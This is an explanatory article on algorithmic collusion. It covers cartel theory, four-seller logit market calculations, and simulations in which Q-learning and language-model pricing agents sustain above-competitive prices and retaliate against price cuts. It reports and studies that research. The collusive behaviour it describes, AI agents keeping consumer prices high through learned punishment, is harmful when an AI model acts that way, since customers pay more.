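# Emergent cartels and market dominance among AI agents

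## How rival sellers can keep prices high without an agreement

A cartel is a group of sellers who restrain competition among themselves to share the profit a monopolist would earn, and who make it costly for any member to cheat. Historically, the members were people who met and agreed on a price. Since the 2000s, economists and computer scientists have asked whether software agents working for rival firms can reach the same outcome on their own. More recently, they have asked whether one agent can take most of a market instead. Most of this research is called "algorithmic collusion".

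The software comes in two main kinds. A learning agent, or learner, is a program that chooses prices, quantities, bids or trades and adjusts its choices to raise its own payoff. A language-model agent uses a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to make these choices from written instructions and a record of past periods.

Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, imagined two online booksellers whose managers each buy a learning program to set prices. Neither manager knows about the other's purchase or understands how the program works. Profits dip a little at first, then prices climb, and after some months both managers are earning more than before and decide to keep the software. Harrington assumed this could happen, since the evidence at the time came from very simplified settings.

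The question has since become practical. Airlines, hotels and retailers have used pricing algorithms for decades. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a study which found that more than a third of the vendors in a sample of best-selling Amazon items had automated their pricing in 2015. Language models now give ordinary businesses cheap access to tools that can set prices, according to *AI and collusion* (2026) from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) describes language-model agents as beginning to set prices, bid, negotiate and trade for firms. In February 2026 the US antitrust agencies opened an inquiry into how competitors may collaborate, and its subjects include algorithmic pricing, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights*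 (2026).

### Competing on price and on quantity

Economists have two standard models of competition among a few sellers. In Bertrand competition, sellers set their prices simultaneously and customers then choose among them. Suppose two sellers offer an identical good that costs each of them c per unit to make. If the price is above c, either seller can take every customer by charging slightly less. The only stable price is therefore c, so competition between just two sellers eliminates all profit.

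In Cournot competition, sellers choose quantities, and the market price depends on their total output. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) simulates a market where the price is 200 minus total output and production costs nothing. With two sellers, each ends up producing about 67 units and earning about 4,444. If both cut production to 50 units, the price would rise to 100 and each would earn 5,000. But if one seller stays at 50, the other can earn 5,625 by producing 75. The temptation to produce more is weaker than in the Bertrand case, because extra output also lowers the price of the seller's own goods.

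Both models yield the same two benchmarks. The competitive benchmark, also called the Nash benchmark, is the outcome at which no seller can raise its current profit by changing only its own choice. The monopoly benchmark is the outcome that maximises the sellers' joint profit. A price or profit above the competitive benchmark is supracompetitive. Competitive prices can still exceed cost. When products differ, some customers will pay a little more for the one they prefer, so sellers keep a margin even if they compete as hard as they can.

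### A market with four sellers

Much of the research on pricing agents uses one particular market with differing products. Calvano and colleagues ran their experiments mainly on a two-seller version. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, extended it to four sellers for an experiment with four language models. The share of customers who buy from seller i is

qᵢ = exp((a − pᵢ)/μ) / [Σⱼ exp((a − pⱼ)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ)]

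Economists call this logit demand. Each product gets a score that rises with its quality a and falls with its price p, and customers divide among the products according to these scores. μ measures how different the products seem to customers; as it shrinks towards zero, the market approaches Bertrand's case of identical goods. The last term, with a₀, represents the outside option of buying nothing. Without that option, customers would have to buy at any price. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) points out that the monopoly price is finite because customers can choose not to buy.

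Lee sets a = 2, a₀ = 0, μ = 0.25 and a unit cost of c = 1. A seller who looks only at its current profit should choose a margin of p − c = μ/(1 − q), where q is its share of customers. A single owner of all four products would choose p − c = μ/(1 − 4q), because it loses only the customers who leave the market, not those who switch between its products. Solving these equations gives the two benchmark prices, and a further calculation gives the best price for a seller who cheats while the other three stay at the monopoly price.

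| Situation | Price | Share of customers per seller | Profit per seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four at the competitive benchmark | 1.331 | 24.6% | 0.0815 |
| All four at the monopoly benchmark | 2.054 | 19.1% | 0.2011 |
| One seller undercuts: the cheat | 1.605 | 58.7% | 0.355 |
| One seller undercuts: each of the others | 2.054 | 9.7% | 0.103 |

Researchers usually report results on a scale between the two benchmarks. The profit index is

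Δ = (π − πN) / (πM − πN)

where π is the average profit per seller, πN the profit at the competitive benchmark and πM the profit at the monopoly benchmark. An average profit of 0.141 in this market gives Δ = 0.5. The index has a trap in it, which Lee notes: a low value need not mean low prices. If all four sellers charged 3, most customers would buy nothing, each seller would earn about 0.034, and Δ would be about −0.4, though customers would be paying far more than a monopolist would ask. For that reason careful studies report prices as well.

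Now suppose the four sellers compete only once. Starting from the monopoly price, each can raise its profit from 0.201 to 0.355 by undercutting the others, who will have no later chance to retaliate. All four have the same reason to cut, so they keep cutting until the price reaches 1.331. No seller can then profitably raise its price alone, because one that charged 2.054 while the rest stayed at 1.331 would keep fewer than 2% of customers and earn about 0.019.

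### How repetition makes a threat possible

When the same sellers compete repeatedly, a price cut today can affect what rivals charge tomorrow. How much this matters to a seller depends on its discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight it puts on next period's profit relative to this period's. If sellers discount only because money earns interest at rate R per period, then δ = 1/(1 + R).

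The simplest arrangement is a trigger strategy, which the economist James Friedman analysed in 1971. Each seller charges the monopoly price as long as everyone has done so in the past. After any deviation, meaning any departure from the going price to gain at the rivals' expense, all sellers return to the competitive price for ever. A seller who goes along with this earns πM in every period, which is worth πM/(1 − δ) in total. A seller who cheats earns πD once, the profit from the best undercut, and πN in every later period, which is worth πD + δπN/(1 − δ). Going along pays if

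πM/(1 − δ) ≥ πD + δπN/(1 − δ)

Multiplying through by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (πD − πM) / (πD − πN)

The numerator is the one-off gain from cheating, and the denominator is the difference between the cheat's profit in the period it cheats and its profit in each period of punishment. In the four-seller market, the condition is δ ≥ (0.3552 − 0.2011)/(0.3552 − 0.0815), or about 0.56.

That number is easy to meet. It corresponds to an interest rate of about 78% per period, and a shop that revises its prices every week faces a far lower rate. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) analyse two sellers with identical goods who must hold each price for T periods. A seller who cheats gets T periods of extra sales before the other can respond, and the threshold is (1/2) to the power 1/T. It is 0.5 when prices can change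 every period and about 0.94 when they stay fixed for twelve. Fast repricing software is often good for customers, but it also shortens the time in which cheating pays.

The threat must also be believable. Ivaldi and colleagues give two conditions: the punishment must cost the cheat enough to prevent deviations, and the other sellers must find it in their own interest to carry it out. A return to competitive pricing meets the second condition, since 1.331 is each seller's best price when the others charge 1.331. A short price war below that level would hurt the cheat more, but it would also hurt the punishers, who would need some longer-term reason to go through with it. There must also be later periods in which to punish cheating. If everyone knows which period is the last, nobody can punish cheating in it, so everyone cuts prices. Cheating in the period before then can't be punished either,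 because prices will fall in the last period regardless, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

### Too many equilibria

The trigger strategy is one of a huge number of possible arrangements. Roughly, under the folk theorem, if players are patient enough, some equilibrium of the repeated game can produce almost any feasible division of profits that gives each player more than the worst its rivals could force on it. In the four-seller market with δ = 0.95, the value Calvano and colleagues use in their baseline, trigger strategies can support every common price between 1.331 and 2.054, as well as many unequal arrangements. Charging the competitive price forever is also an equilibrium.

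The theorem shows that high prices are possible without an agreement, not that they are likely. Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that theory identifies the possible equilibria of an industry but does not yet predict which of them will emerge. People who meet in secret can choose one by talking, but agents that cannot talk have to reach one some other way, and game theory alone explains very little about how.

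An individually rational learner pursues only its own profit. Nobody instructs it to cooperate or to care about joint profit, and in the usual set-up it treats rivals' prices as one more feature of its surroundings, which computer scientists call independent learning. "Rational" describes the learner's goal and does not imply that it will succeed. Mathematicians can prove that some learning methods eventually find the best policy for a single learner in an unchanging environment. Calvano and colleagues explain that this guarantee lapses with several learners because each one's environment includes the others, who are changing their behaviour at the same time. Researchers mostly have to run such programs to find out whether they settle at all, and on which of the many equilibria, if any.

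### More sellers and poorer information

With identical goods, n sellers at the monopoly price each earn 1/n of the total profit every period, while a seller that undercuts the others takes all of it for one period and earns nothing afterwards. The trigger condition becomes δ ≥ 1 − 1/n. Adding sellers makes the monopoly price harder to sustain, because each seller has a smaller profit to protect and more customers to gain by undercutting. At a discount factor of 0.6, two sellers can sustain the monopoly price, but three cannot.

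The same calculation gives lower thresholds for the logit market with Lee's parameters and two, three or four sellers, but they rise in the same way.

| Number of sellers | Threshold for δ, identical goods | Threshold for δ, logit market |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

The logit thresholds are lower because an undercut no longer captures the whole market. Some customers stay with the product they like.

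These figures describe only whether a cartel could hold together. Sellers who cannot communicate must also find the same price, and Ivaldi and colleagues think this too becomes harder in larger groups, though they admit that there is little economic literature on the point. The limited evidence from real markets is consistent with their view. Davies, Olczak and Coles (2007), in *Tacit Collusion, Firm Asymmetries and Numbers*, examined European merger decisions and found that the Commission saw a risk of collusion without communication almost only in markets with two sellers of similar size. By contrast, the prosecuted cartels in Davies and Olczak's sample had six members on average, often of very unequal size. Both findings are indirect evidence because they concern cases that an authority chose to pursue, but they suggest that communication lets larger and less evenly matched groups hold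 together.

High prices are also harder to sustain when sellers cannot see each other's prices. The economist George Stigler pointed out in 1964 that nobody can punish a secret discount, and Edward Green and Robert Porter later formalized the idea. In the simplified version that Ivaldi and colleagues present, two sellers see only their own sales, and with probability m demand disappears for a period. A seller with no customers cannot tell whether demand disappeared or the rival cheated. If it never retaliated, the rival could cheat freely and blame low demand. It therefore has to start a price war after any period without sales, even if both sellers kept their prices high. Even when the punishment is an endless price war, the sellers must be patient enough that δ ≥ 1/(2(1 − m)). That threshold is 0.5 when demand never fails and 0.625 when it fails one period in five. If demand fails more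 than half the time, no degree of patience is enough. People studying price data therefore cannot assume that a price war means a cartel has ended, because occasional price wars may be part of how the cartel works.

### High prices that nobody enforces

In explicit collusion, sellers communicate and agree to restrain competition. The Competition and Markets Authority describes a 2016 case in which two online poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon, then used pricing software to carry out the agreement. In tacit collusion, sellers restrain competition in the same way without communicating or agreeing to do so. Competition law has much more difficulty with tacit collusion because it mostly targets agreements between firms.

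In both cases, economists require enforcement, meaning that rivals respond to a deviation in a way that makes it unprofitable. Harrington defines collusion by this scheme of reward and punishment rather than by the level of prices. For instance, a government could impose a minimum price above the competitive level, and customers would pay more without any collusion among the sellers.

For pricing programs, the distinction matters in practice. Four crude programs in the logit market could each add a fixed markup to cost and happen to arrive at a price of 2.05. Four programs following the trigger strategy could charge the same price. The two markets would have identical price records, and Δ would be about 1 in both. If one seller then cut its price to 1.605, it would gain about 0.154 per period among the crude programs for as long as it kept the lower price, because the others don't react.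 Among the trigger programs, it would gain 0.154 once and then lose about 0.12 in every later period. The second market contains a cartel, while the first has only a cartel-like outcome, meaning prices or profits near the monopoly benchmark, whatever keeps them there.

Customers pay the same whether high prices come from an enforced cartel or from agents that misread their market, but the cause may affect how long those prices last. Calvano and colleagues argue that firms would soon discard programs that badly fail to optimise, whereas high prices that rest on good strategies could last. This seems right, but it assumes that someone at the firm notices the missed profit, and Harrington's two booksellers would have been very happy with the profit they made. Tran and Yu add that the two cases call for different remedies. If agents are misreading their market, a single better program might be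 enough to bring prices down.

### Cartels and dominant sellers

Several sellers can hold monopoly profit jointly, or one can take it alone. A seller, or one model acting for many sellers, is dominant when it takes a large and lasting share of sales or gains. Cartel members must hold back from taking each other's customers, whereas a dominant seller may have reached its position by taking customers from its rivals. European Union law has a separate prohibition on abusing a dominant position. In September 2026 the European Commission adopted its first guidelines on abuses that exclude competitors, according to its *Application of Article 102 TFEU*. The guidelines treat dominance as generally unlikely below a market share of 40% but do not rule it out, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Publishes Landmark Guidelines on Exclusionary Abuses by Dominant Companies*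 (2026).

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, or HHI, is the usual measure of how unevenly sellers divide a market. It is the sum of the squares of the sellers' percentage shares. The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, which have an HHI of 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. A market with a single seller has an HHI of 10,000, and the US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800.

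The HHI is useful for detecting dominance but nearly useless for detecting a cartel. In the four-seller logit market, each seller makes a quarter of all sales at both the competitive price and the monopoly price, so the index is 2,500 in either case. When one seller cheats on the cartel by cutting its price, its share of sales jumps to about 67% and the index rises to roughly 4,800, even though customers are paying less. One such period does not amount to dominance because the seller doesn't keep that share.

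When sellers use pricing software, the concentration index also depends on whether market shares are counted by shop or by whatever sets the price. Suppose four shops each have a quarter of sales, and the same model sets prices for three of them. The index is 2,500 if each shop is counted separately, but 75² + 25², or 6,250, if the three that share a model are counted as one.

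## Two Q-learning programs that set prices

Calvano and colleagues started the modern debate with an experiment in which two copies of a simple learning program each set prices for one seller in a two-seller version of the logit market. The programs were given no information about demand, could not communicate, and were rewarded only for their own profit. Once their behaviour settled, they were charging prices well above the competitive benchmark.

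Earlier simulations had also produced high prices, but it was unclear whether the programs were colluding. In 2008 the computer scientists Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak found that learning programs in a Cournot market restricted their output. The programs restricted it even more when they had no memory of past periods and so could not punish a rival for what it had done. Calvano and colleagues therefore studied both the prices their programs charged and how the programs reacted to a price cut.

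### How Q-learning works

The program in the experiment uses Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error that Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989. It keeps a table with a row for each situation, called a state, and a column for each action. The number in each cell, called the Q-value, estimates the total discounted profit from taking that action in that state and acting as well as possible afterwards.

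In this market the action is a price, and the state is the pair of prices the two sellers charged last period. With 15 possible prices, there are 15 × 15 = 225 states and 225 × 15 = 3,375 cells. Because the state includes last period's prices, a program can punish its rival for cutting prices by charging less than it would if the rival had kept them high.

After each period the program updates the one cell it has just used:

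new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the old state, a the price the program chose, π the profit it earned and s′ the new state. The last term is the highest value in the new state's row, discounted by one period. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one new experience shifts the old estimate.

Suppose both sellers charged 1.78 last period. If they did so for ever, each would earn 0.323 per period, worth 0.323/(1 − 0.95) = 6.46 in total at the experiment's discount factor of 0.95. Assume the table already holds that value for charging 1.78 again. Assume also that it holds 6.48 for cutting the price to 1.58, so that a cut looks slightly better. The program cuts, its rival stays at 1.78, and the program earns 0.355. But the rival tends to lower its own price after a cut, so the best value in the new state's row is only 6.20. With α = 0.15,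 the update is

0.85 × 6.48 + 0.15 × (0.355 + 0.95 × 6.20) ≈ 6.445

The cut raised profit this period, but the cut's estimated value fell below 6.46. The next time the program is in this state and picks the price with the highest estimated value, it will charge 1.78.

A program that always picked the price with the highest value would never learn about most of its options. Q-learning programs therefore explore by sometimes choosing a price at random. In this experiment the probability of a random choice in period t is e^(−βt), where β sets how quickly exploration fades. At the value of β that the economists examined most closely, four millionths, the programs start by choosing every price at random. They choose at random about two-thirds of the time after 100,000 periods, 14% of the time after 500,000, and less than 2% of the time after a million.

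### What the two programs learned

The 15 prices ran from 1.43, just below the competitive price of 1.47, to 1.97, just above the monopoly price of 1.92. Calvano and colleagues tried 100 values of α and 100 of β, and ran 1,000 sessions for each combination. A session ended when neither program's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 periods in a row, or after a billion periods.

Nearly all sessions settled, after between about 400,000 and several million periods. The average profit index Δ was between 0.7 and 0.9 across the whole range of α and β. At the combination studied in detail, with α = 0.15, it was 0.85. The two programs charged the same constant price in 28% of the sessions at that combination and different constant prices in another 37%. In the rest, prices moved in a repeating cycle, usually of two periods.

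High profits could still have come from two programs that had failed to learn a more profitable strategy. To check, the economists froze one program's final strategy and calculated the other's best response to it. In about half of the sessions, both programs were playing a best response along the path that prices actually took. When they were not, a program gave up on average only about 0.2% of its discounted profit. A better program could therefore have gained little, at least against a rival that had stopped learning.

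Two further tests removed the conditions that collusion needs. When the programs had no memory, profits were only slightly above the competitive level. When the discount factor fell to 0.35, Δ dropped to 0.16, and the coarse price grid alone could account for 0.12 of that, since sellers who round the competitive price up to the next available one earn a little extra. Contrary to this pattern, profits rose slightly as the discount factor fell further, which the economists attribute to a side effect on the speed of learning.

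They also changed the market in several ways, one at a time.

| Market | Δ |
|---|---|
| Two sellers with equal costs | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| Two sellers, one with half the other's unit cost | 0.76 |
| Random changes in demand, smaller and larger | 0.80 and 0.70 |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | below 0.60 |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 0.70 |

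Adding sellers reduced profits, as theory predicts, but part of the fall came from the learning method, because a market with four sellers needs a table of over 750,000 cells and the programs explored each cell far less often. With three sellers and more exploration, Δ rose to about 0.75. Older laboratory experiments with human sellers rarely found tacit collusion among three sellers and almost never among four.

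Unequal costs had a smaller effect than economists might have expected. Joint profit would have been highest if the low-cost seller had expanded and the other had shrunk, but the programs had no way to compensate the one that shrank. They settled instead on prices that gave the high-cost seller a disproportionate share of the gain, which lowered total profit.

### Forcing one program to cheat

In the best-known part of the experiment, the economists waited until the programs had settled, then overrode one of them for a single period and made it charge the price that would maximize its profit for that period. The other program kept following its own table, and from the next period the overridden program went back to following its own.

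The rival responded by cutting its price. Both sellers then charged low prices for a few periods and gradually returned to near their earlier prices, usually within five to seven periods. The seller forced to cut first ended up worse off in more than 95% of cases. In sessions that had settled at 1.78, the rival dropped its price to about 1.54, and the seller that cut first lost 3–4% of its discounted profit. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* describes the learned retaliation as a huge, disproportionate price cut. The retaliation was disproportionate when the undercut was small, but it was not huge, because prices stayed above the competitive level throughout.

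Any stable system returns to rest after a disturbance, so the return to high prices does not by itself show punishment. Small price cuts provide better evidence. When the economists lowered one program's price only from 1.78 to 1.74, both programs' prices fell to around 1.55 in the next period, well below the cut itself. A system drifting back to its resting point would not be expected to move further away first. The program whose price had been cut also lowered its own price as soon as it regained control, even though its rival had charged a high price the period before. Its table already gave a low price the highest value in that state, which makes sense if a price war usually follows. Harsher punishment was also correlated with higher profits across the different values of α and β, with a coefficient of 0.76.

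The programs never learned the trigger strategy, which punishes a price cut forever. Both programs experimented at random, so one would soon have undercut the other by accident, and the endless punishment would have kept both prices low. The strategies that survived could recover from such accidents.

These threats were not fully credible in the strict sense, though, because the programs' strategies were very rarely best responses in every state. Averaged across all states, they earned less than 2% below the discounted profit of a best response. The punishments did deter cheating, as the economists' definition of collusion requires. Other researchers have since argued that high prices in such simulations come from errors in learning. In 2026, Tran and Yu studied enforcement among language-model agents.

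### Taking turns, and hidden rivals

Real sellers rarely change prices at the same moment. Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, had two Q-learning programs take turns setting prices, so each price stayed fixed while the rival responded. The sellers offered identical goods, production cost nothing, and the monopoly price was 0.5. Each program saw only its rival's current price.

With seven possible prices and 500,000 periods of learning, 667 of 1,000 runs ended in a collusive equilibrium, meaning that profits were above the competitive benchmark and neither program could do better given the other's strategy. In 241 of them, the price was exactly the monopoly price. Klein forced a price cut in those 241 runs and again found that a price war followed, which made cheating unprofitable. In each run, the price then jumped straight back to the monopoly level, but the runs recovered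 at different times, so the average price rose gradually.

The result changed when Klein allowed 25 prices. Almost no runs reached an equilibrium. Most fell into Edgeworth cycles, in which the sellers undercut each other in small steps until one of them jumps back to a high price and the undercutting starts again. The same program made the costly jump every time, while its rival waited and earned more. Average profits were still above the competitive level, but the program that kept jumping could have done better with another strategy, so these runs are better described as cartel-like outcomes than as cartels.

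In *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*, Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021) prevented the programs from seeing each other's choices. The sellers choose quantities and see only the market price, which equals a demand level, either 290 or 310, minus total output. The competitive output is 100 units each, and the monopoly output is 75 each. A seller that produces 75 and sees a price of 140 cannot tell whether its rival also produced 75 when demand was low or cheated by producing 95 when demand was high.

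The programs still learned to collude, though not fully. When the price fell low enough, they increased output for several periods, sharply at first and then less, before returning to their earlier levels. Both weak demand and cheating set off these price wars, much as in Green and Porter's theory. Profits fell as the price became a less reliable sign of what the rival had done. Hiding rivals' individual choices would weaken this kind of collusion but might not prevent it.

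### Would it work outside the simulation?

The most obvious objection is that the programs learn too slowly. At the midpoint of the range of α and β, the original programs needed 850,000 periods on average to settle. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, use Amazon's 15-minute price updates as a benchmark, and at that pace 850,000 periods would take about 24 years. *Artificial Collusion*, a critique in the journal *Management Science*, argues that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to the firm's own objective. With a discount factor of 0.95, profit 100 periods from now counts for about 0.6% of profit today, so a firm with those preferences would have no reason to wait hundreds of thousands of periods. Raising the discount factor almost to 1 does not solve this, because Q-learning then learns badly.

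Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise long before the programs settle, and that firms could train their software offline, in a simulated market, before using it. Faster methods also exist, such as deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table with a neural network so that one experience can change the estimates for many similar states at once. Later simulations with more advanced methods have also produced prices above the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues did not use such methods in the original experiment because they involve many design choices with no clear economic meaning.

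A second objection is that the simulated market hardly changes. The tests with random demand and random entry address this only in part. The results were weakest with entry and exit, where both programs played best responses in fewer than 10% of sessions and cheating was profitable in a sizeable fraction of cases. Calvano and colleagues had not tested lasting changes in one firm's costs or demand, which could be even harder for the programs to handle. If a rival lowers its price because its costs have fallen, a program without data on those costs cannot easily distinguish the price cut from cheating.

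A program trained offline may learn to cooperate only with the partner it trained with. When the economists paired trained programs with new rivals, Δ fell from 0.85 to about 0.2. It then recovered to a somewhat lower level than before, in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Luo and colleagues put the recovery time in such studies at roughly 40,000 rounds, which is still more than a year at 15 minutes per round.

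They also asked whether firms would choose collusive software. They model this choice as a game of its own, which they call a meta-game. They first trained 500 pairs of Q-learning programs and sorted the strategies by how well they cooperated with their training partner and how well they held up against an opponent that tried to exploit them. In the meta-game, each firm picks a type of trained strategy and a learning rate, and its program then faces a rival it did not train with. The firm's payoff is its profit over a limited number of rounds, usually 10,000, or about three months of price updates on Amazon. In equilibrium, neither firm would earn more by switching to another available option.

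When both sellers had a unit cost of 1, in one equilibrium each firm chose a fast learning rate of 0.5 and a strategy that had produced strong collusion in training but was open to exploitation. Δ reached about 0.7. In another equilibrium, where firms mixed several options, it was about 0.5. Collusion can therefore return within months of a change of partner, even when firms choose their software selfishly. Pairs that had trained together exceeded 0.8 with little or no further learning. Luo and colleagues suggest that such a quick start could help investigators spot firms that had coordinated beforehand.

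The result is sensitive to the set-up. Collusion weakened over shorter horizons and when programs started with more pessimistic estimates of future profit. Even lowering both sellers' costs from 1 to 0.8 changed the equilibrium in which both firms made the same definite choice, so that they now chose strategies that had colluded little in training. The firms also trained for free in simulations with the correct costs and product qualities, whereas a real firm would first have to build a good model of its market.

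A smaller test used language-model agents running on GPT-5 mini, with four possible prices and 50 rounds. Agents that began with a record of play against cooperative opponents reached two equilibria close to full collusion. An agent with no such record charged the competitive price unless the game started at high prices.

Unequal costs made the biggest difference among the Q-learning programs. When one seller's unit cost was 1 and the other's was 0.8, collusion no longer persisted. The low-cost firm did best with a competitive strategy that barely adapted, because it had more to gain from undercutting its rival. The original experiment had found a Δ of 0.76 with a much larger cost difference, but both sellers there had to use the same learning method and settings, so the low-cost seller could not choose more competitive software.

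## High prices produced by mistakes in learning

In *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model*, Waltman and Kaymak (2008) called the low output of their memoryless programs collusion. They used the word for any outcome in which joint profit exceeds the competitive level, as *Which Policy Effects Do Causal Estimators Recover* (2026) explains. Because nothing enforced the low output, it was only a cartel-like outcome, and something in the way the programs learned must have kept output down.

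Lack of memory alone does not make programs restrict output. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a similar simulation with two memoryless Q-learning programs. The competitive quantity was 3 units each and the monopoly quantity about 2.25. The programs settled at 2.95 on average, which is almost fully competitive. The outcome depends on details such as which estimates a program updates, what values it starts with and how it experiments.

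### Two learners that stop competing

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) uses a market simple enough to work through by hand. Two sellers offer identical goods that cost nothing to make, and each can charge either 0.5 or 2. Customers buy from the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are equal, and total demand is 3 minus the lower price. A seller's profit for each pair of prices is as follows:

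| | Rival charges 2 | Rival charges 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Seller charges 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.625 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Charging 0.5 earns more whatever the rival does, but both sellers earn more if they both charge 2.

Suppose two sellers each use a memoryless Q-learning program with a discount factor of zero, so that only current profit counts. Each program keeps one estimate of the profit from a low price and another for a high price. Every period it charges the price with the higher estimate, then moves that estimate halfway towards the profit it earned (a learning rate of 0.5) and leaves the other unchanged. Both programs start with an estimate of 2 for the low price and 1.5 for the high price. These are deliberately too high, since no seller can earn more than 1.25. Programmers often use such optimistic starting values to make a program try all its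 options.

| Period | Price both charge | Profit each | Estimate for 0.5 afterwards | Estimate for 2 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 1.313 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.313 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.969 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.969 | 1.125 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.969 | 1.063 |

From period 4 onwards, both sellers charge 2. The estimate for the high price falls towards 1 but never below it, while the estimate for the low price stays at 0.969. Either seller could now earn 1.25 by charging 0.5, but neither program learns this because each has tried the low price only when its rival was charging it too.

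The result depends on the two programs choosing the same price at the same time. If the second seller starts with its two estimates swapped, the programs keep choosing different prices, and the one charging 2 earns nothing. After a few such periods, both programs have a low estimate of what the high price earns, and from the ninth period on they both charge 0.5.

### Learning about the other price

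The programs in this example use asynchronous updating, which means they revise only the estimate for the price they charged. With synchronous updating, a program also calculates what it would have earned at every other price, given what its rival did, and revises all its estimates each period.

Synchronous updating removes the high prices. In period 1 both sellers charge 0.5 as before, and each program's estimate for that price falls to 1.313. But each program now also calculates that it would have earned nothing by charging 2 against a rival at 0.5, so its estimate for 2 falls from 1.5 to 0.75. Both keep charging 0.5 from then on. Synchronous updating also works if it starts after both sellers have settled at 2. Each program then calculates that 0.5 would have earned 1.25, raises its estimate for 0.5 from 0.969 to about 1.11, and cuts its price in the next period.

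In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) found the same contrast in simulations of a larger market, where the unit cost was 2, customers would pay up to 10, and programs chose among 100 prices. Asynchronous updating could lead to prices close to the monopoly level, and synchronous updating to competitive ones. Banchio and Mantegazza later proved that, in this market, synchronous programs that occasionally experiment can only settle at 2.03 or 2.13, the two competitive prices on the grid. Tran and Yu report that synchronous updating also removes a learning error among programs that trade assets.

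Synchronous updating has the drawback of needing more information. A seller usually knows how much it sold at the price it charged, but to calculate how much it would have sold at 99 other prices, it needs its rival's price and a reasonably good model of demand. Asker and colleagues found that even simple economic reasoning changed the asynchronous programs' prices significantly, so a rough model may help considerably.

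### Estimates that move together

A single experiment could end the high prices in the worked example. If one program tried 0.5 once while its rival charged 2, both would settle permanently on 0.5 within a few periods. Real programs keep experimenting, so one might expect this kind of mistake to correct itself.

Banchio and Mantegazza show that it need not. In their main model, two players each have two dollars and decide whether to invest them in a shared pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and split equally. If both invest, each gets 2g. If neither does, each keeps 2. If only one invests, that player gets g and the other gets 2 + g. Not investing is always better for the individual, as undercutting is for a seller. The players use memoryless Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.05 and choose at random 10% of the time.

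When g is large, the two programs cooperate most of the time, in irregular cycles. While both are investing, an occasional experiment with holding back earns a high payoff, so the estimate for holding back slowly rises until one program switches. Its partner now loses money by investing and soon switches too. Both then hold back every period and earn only 2, so the estimate for holding back falls fast. They rarely try investing, so the estimate for investing hardly changes and still reflects the time when both invested. Before long investing looks better again, and both return to it at about the same time.

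Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The programs experiment independently, but each one's estimates depend on what the other does, so the errors in those estimates become correlated. More experimentation breaks the link. If each program chooses at random with probability ε, cooperation can last only when

ε < 1 − √((2 − g)/g)

For g = 1.2 the limit is about 18%, and for g = 1.8 it is about 67%. Studies of Q-learning in games usually use 10% or less. Below the limit, the programs may still learn to hold back, depending on their starting estimates. The proof treats learning as a smooth process and assumes that both programs start with the same estimates, but cooperation also appears in simulations without that assumption.

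Banchio and Mantegazza regard spontaneous coupling as a form of collusion and argue that its outcomes are indistinguishable from those of a cartel whose members cannot observe each other perfectly. The price record does look the same. One seller cuts its price, the other follows, both charge low prices for a while, and then both go back up, much as in the price wars Green and Porter described. But in a controlled test the programs would not react as cartel members do, because once a memoryless program stops updating its estimates, it charges the same price whatever its rival has just done.

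### How much experimentation is enough

Other critics blame high prices on a lack of exploration more generally. According to Lee, Abada and Lambin (2023) showed that insufficient exploration can produce seemingly collusive outcomes. *Artificial Collusion* reports that Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, in *Collusion by mistake* (2024), found that more sophisticated programs tended to defect to competitive prices. If high prices came from skilful cooperation, better programs should sustain them more reliably.

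A program can get stuck simply because it gradually stops trying alternatives. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves a version of this, showing that programs that remember past prices lock in supracompetitive prices with positive probability if their experimentation is limited. The proof gives a minimum for that probability but does not show how often each possible outcome occurs.

More exploration can be slow to lower prices. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, study two memoryless programs in a class of games that includes Bertrand competition with identical goods. They prove that if the programs keep experimenting at a low constant rate, only the competitive outcome survives in the long run. In their simulations, however, the time needed to reach that outcome grows faster than exponentially as the discount factor rises.

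The delay comes from how Q-learning values a bad price. Suppose two sellers each earn 1 per period at a high price, and the discount factor is 0.95. Charging that price for ever is worth 20. If a program tries a very low price that earns 0.1, it values that price at 0.1 plus 0.95 × 20, or 19.1, because the calculation assumes a return to the high price next period. The program therefore values the low price almost as highly as the high one, although charging it for ever would be worth only 2.

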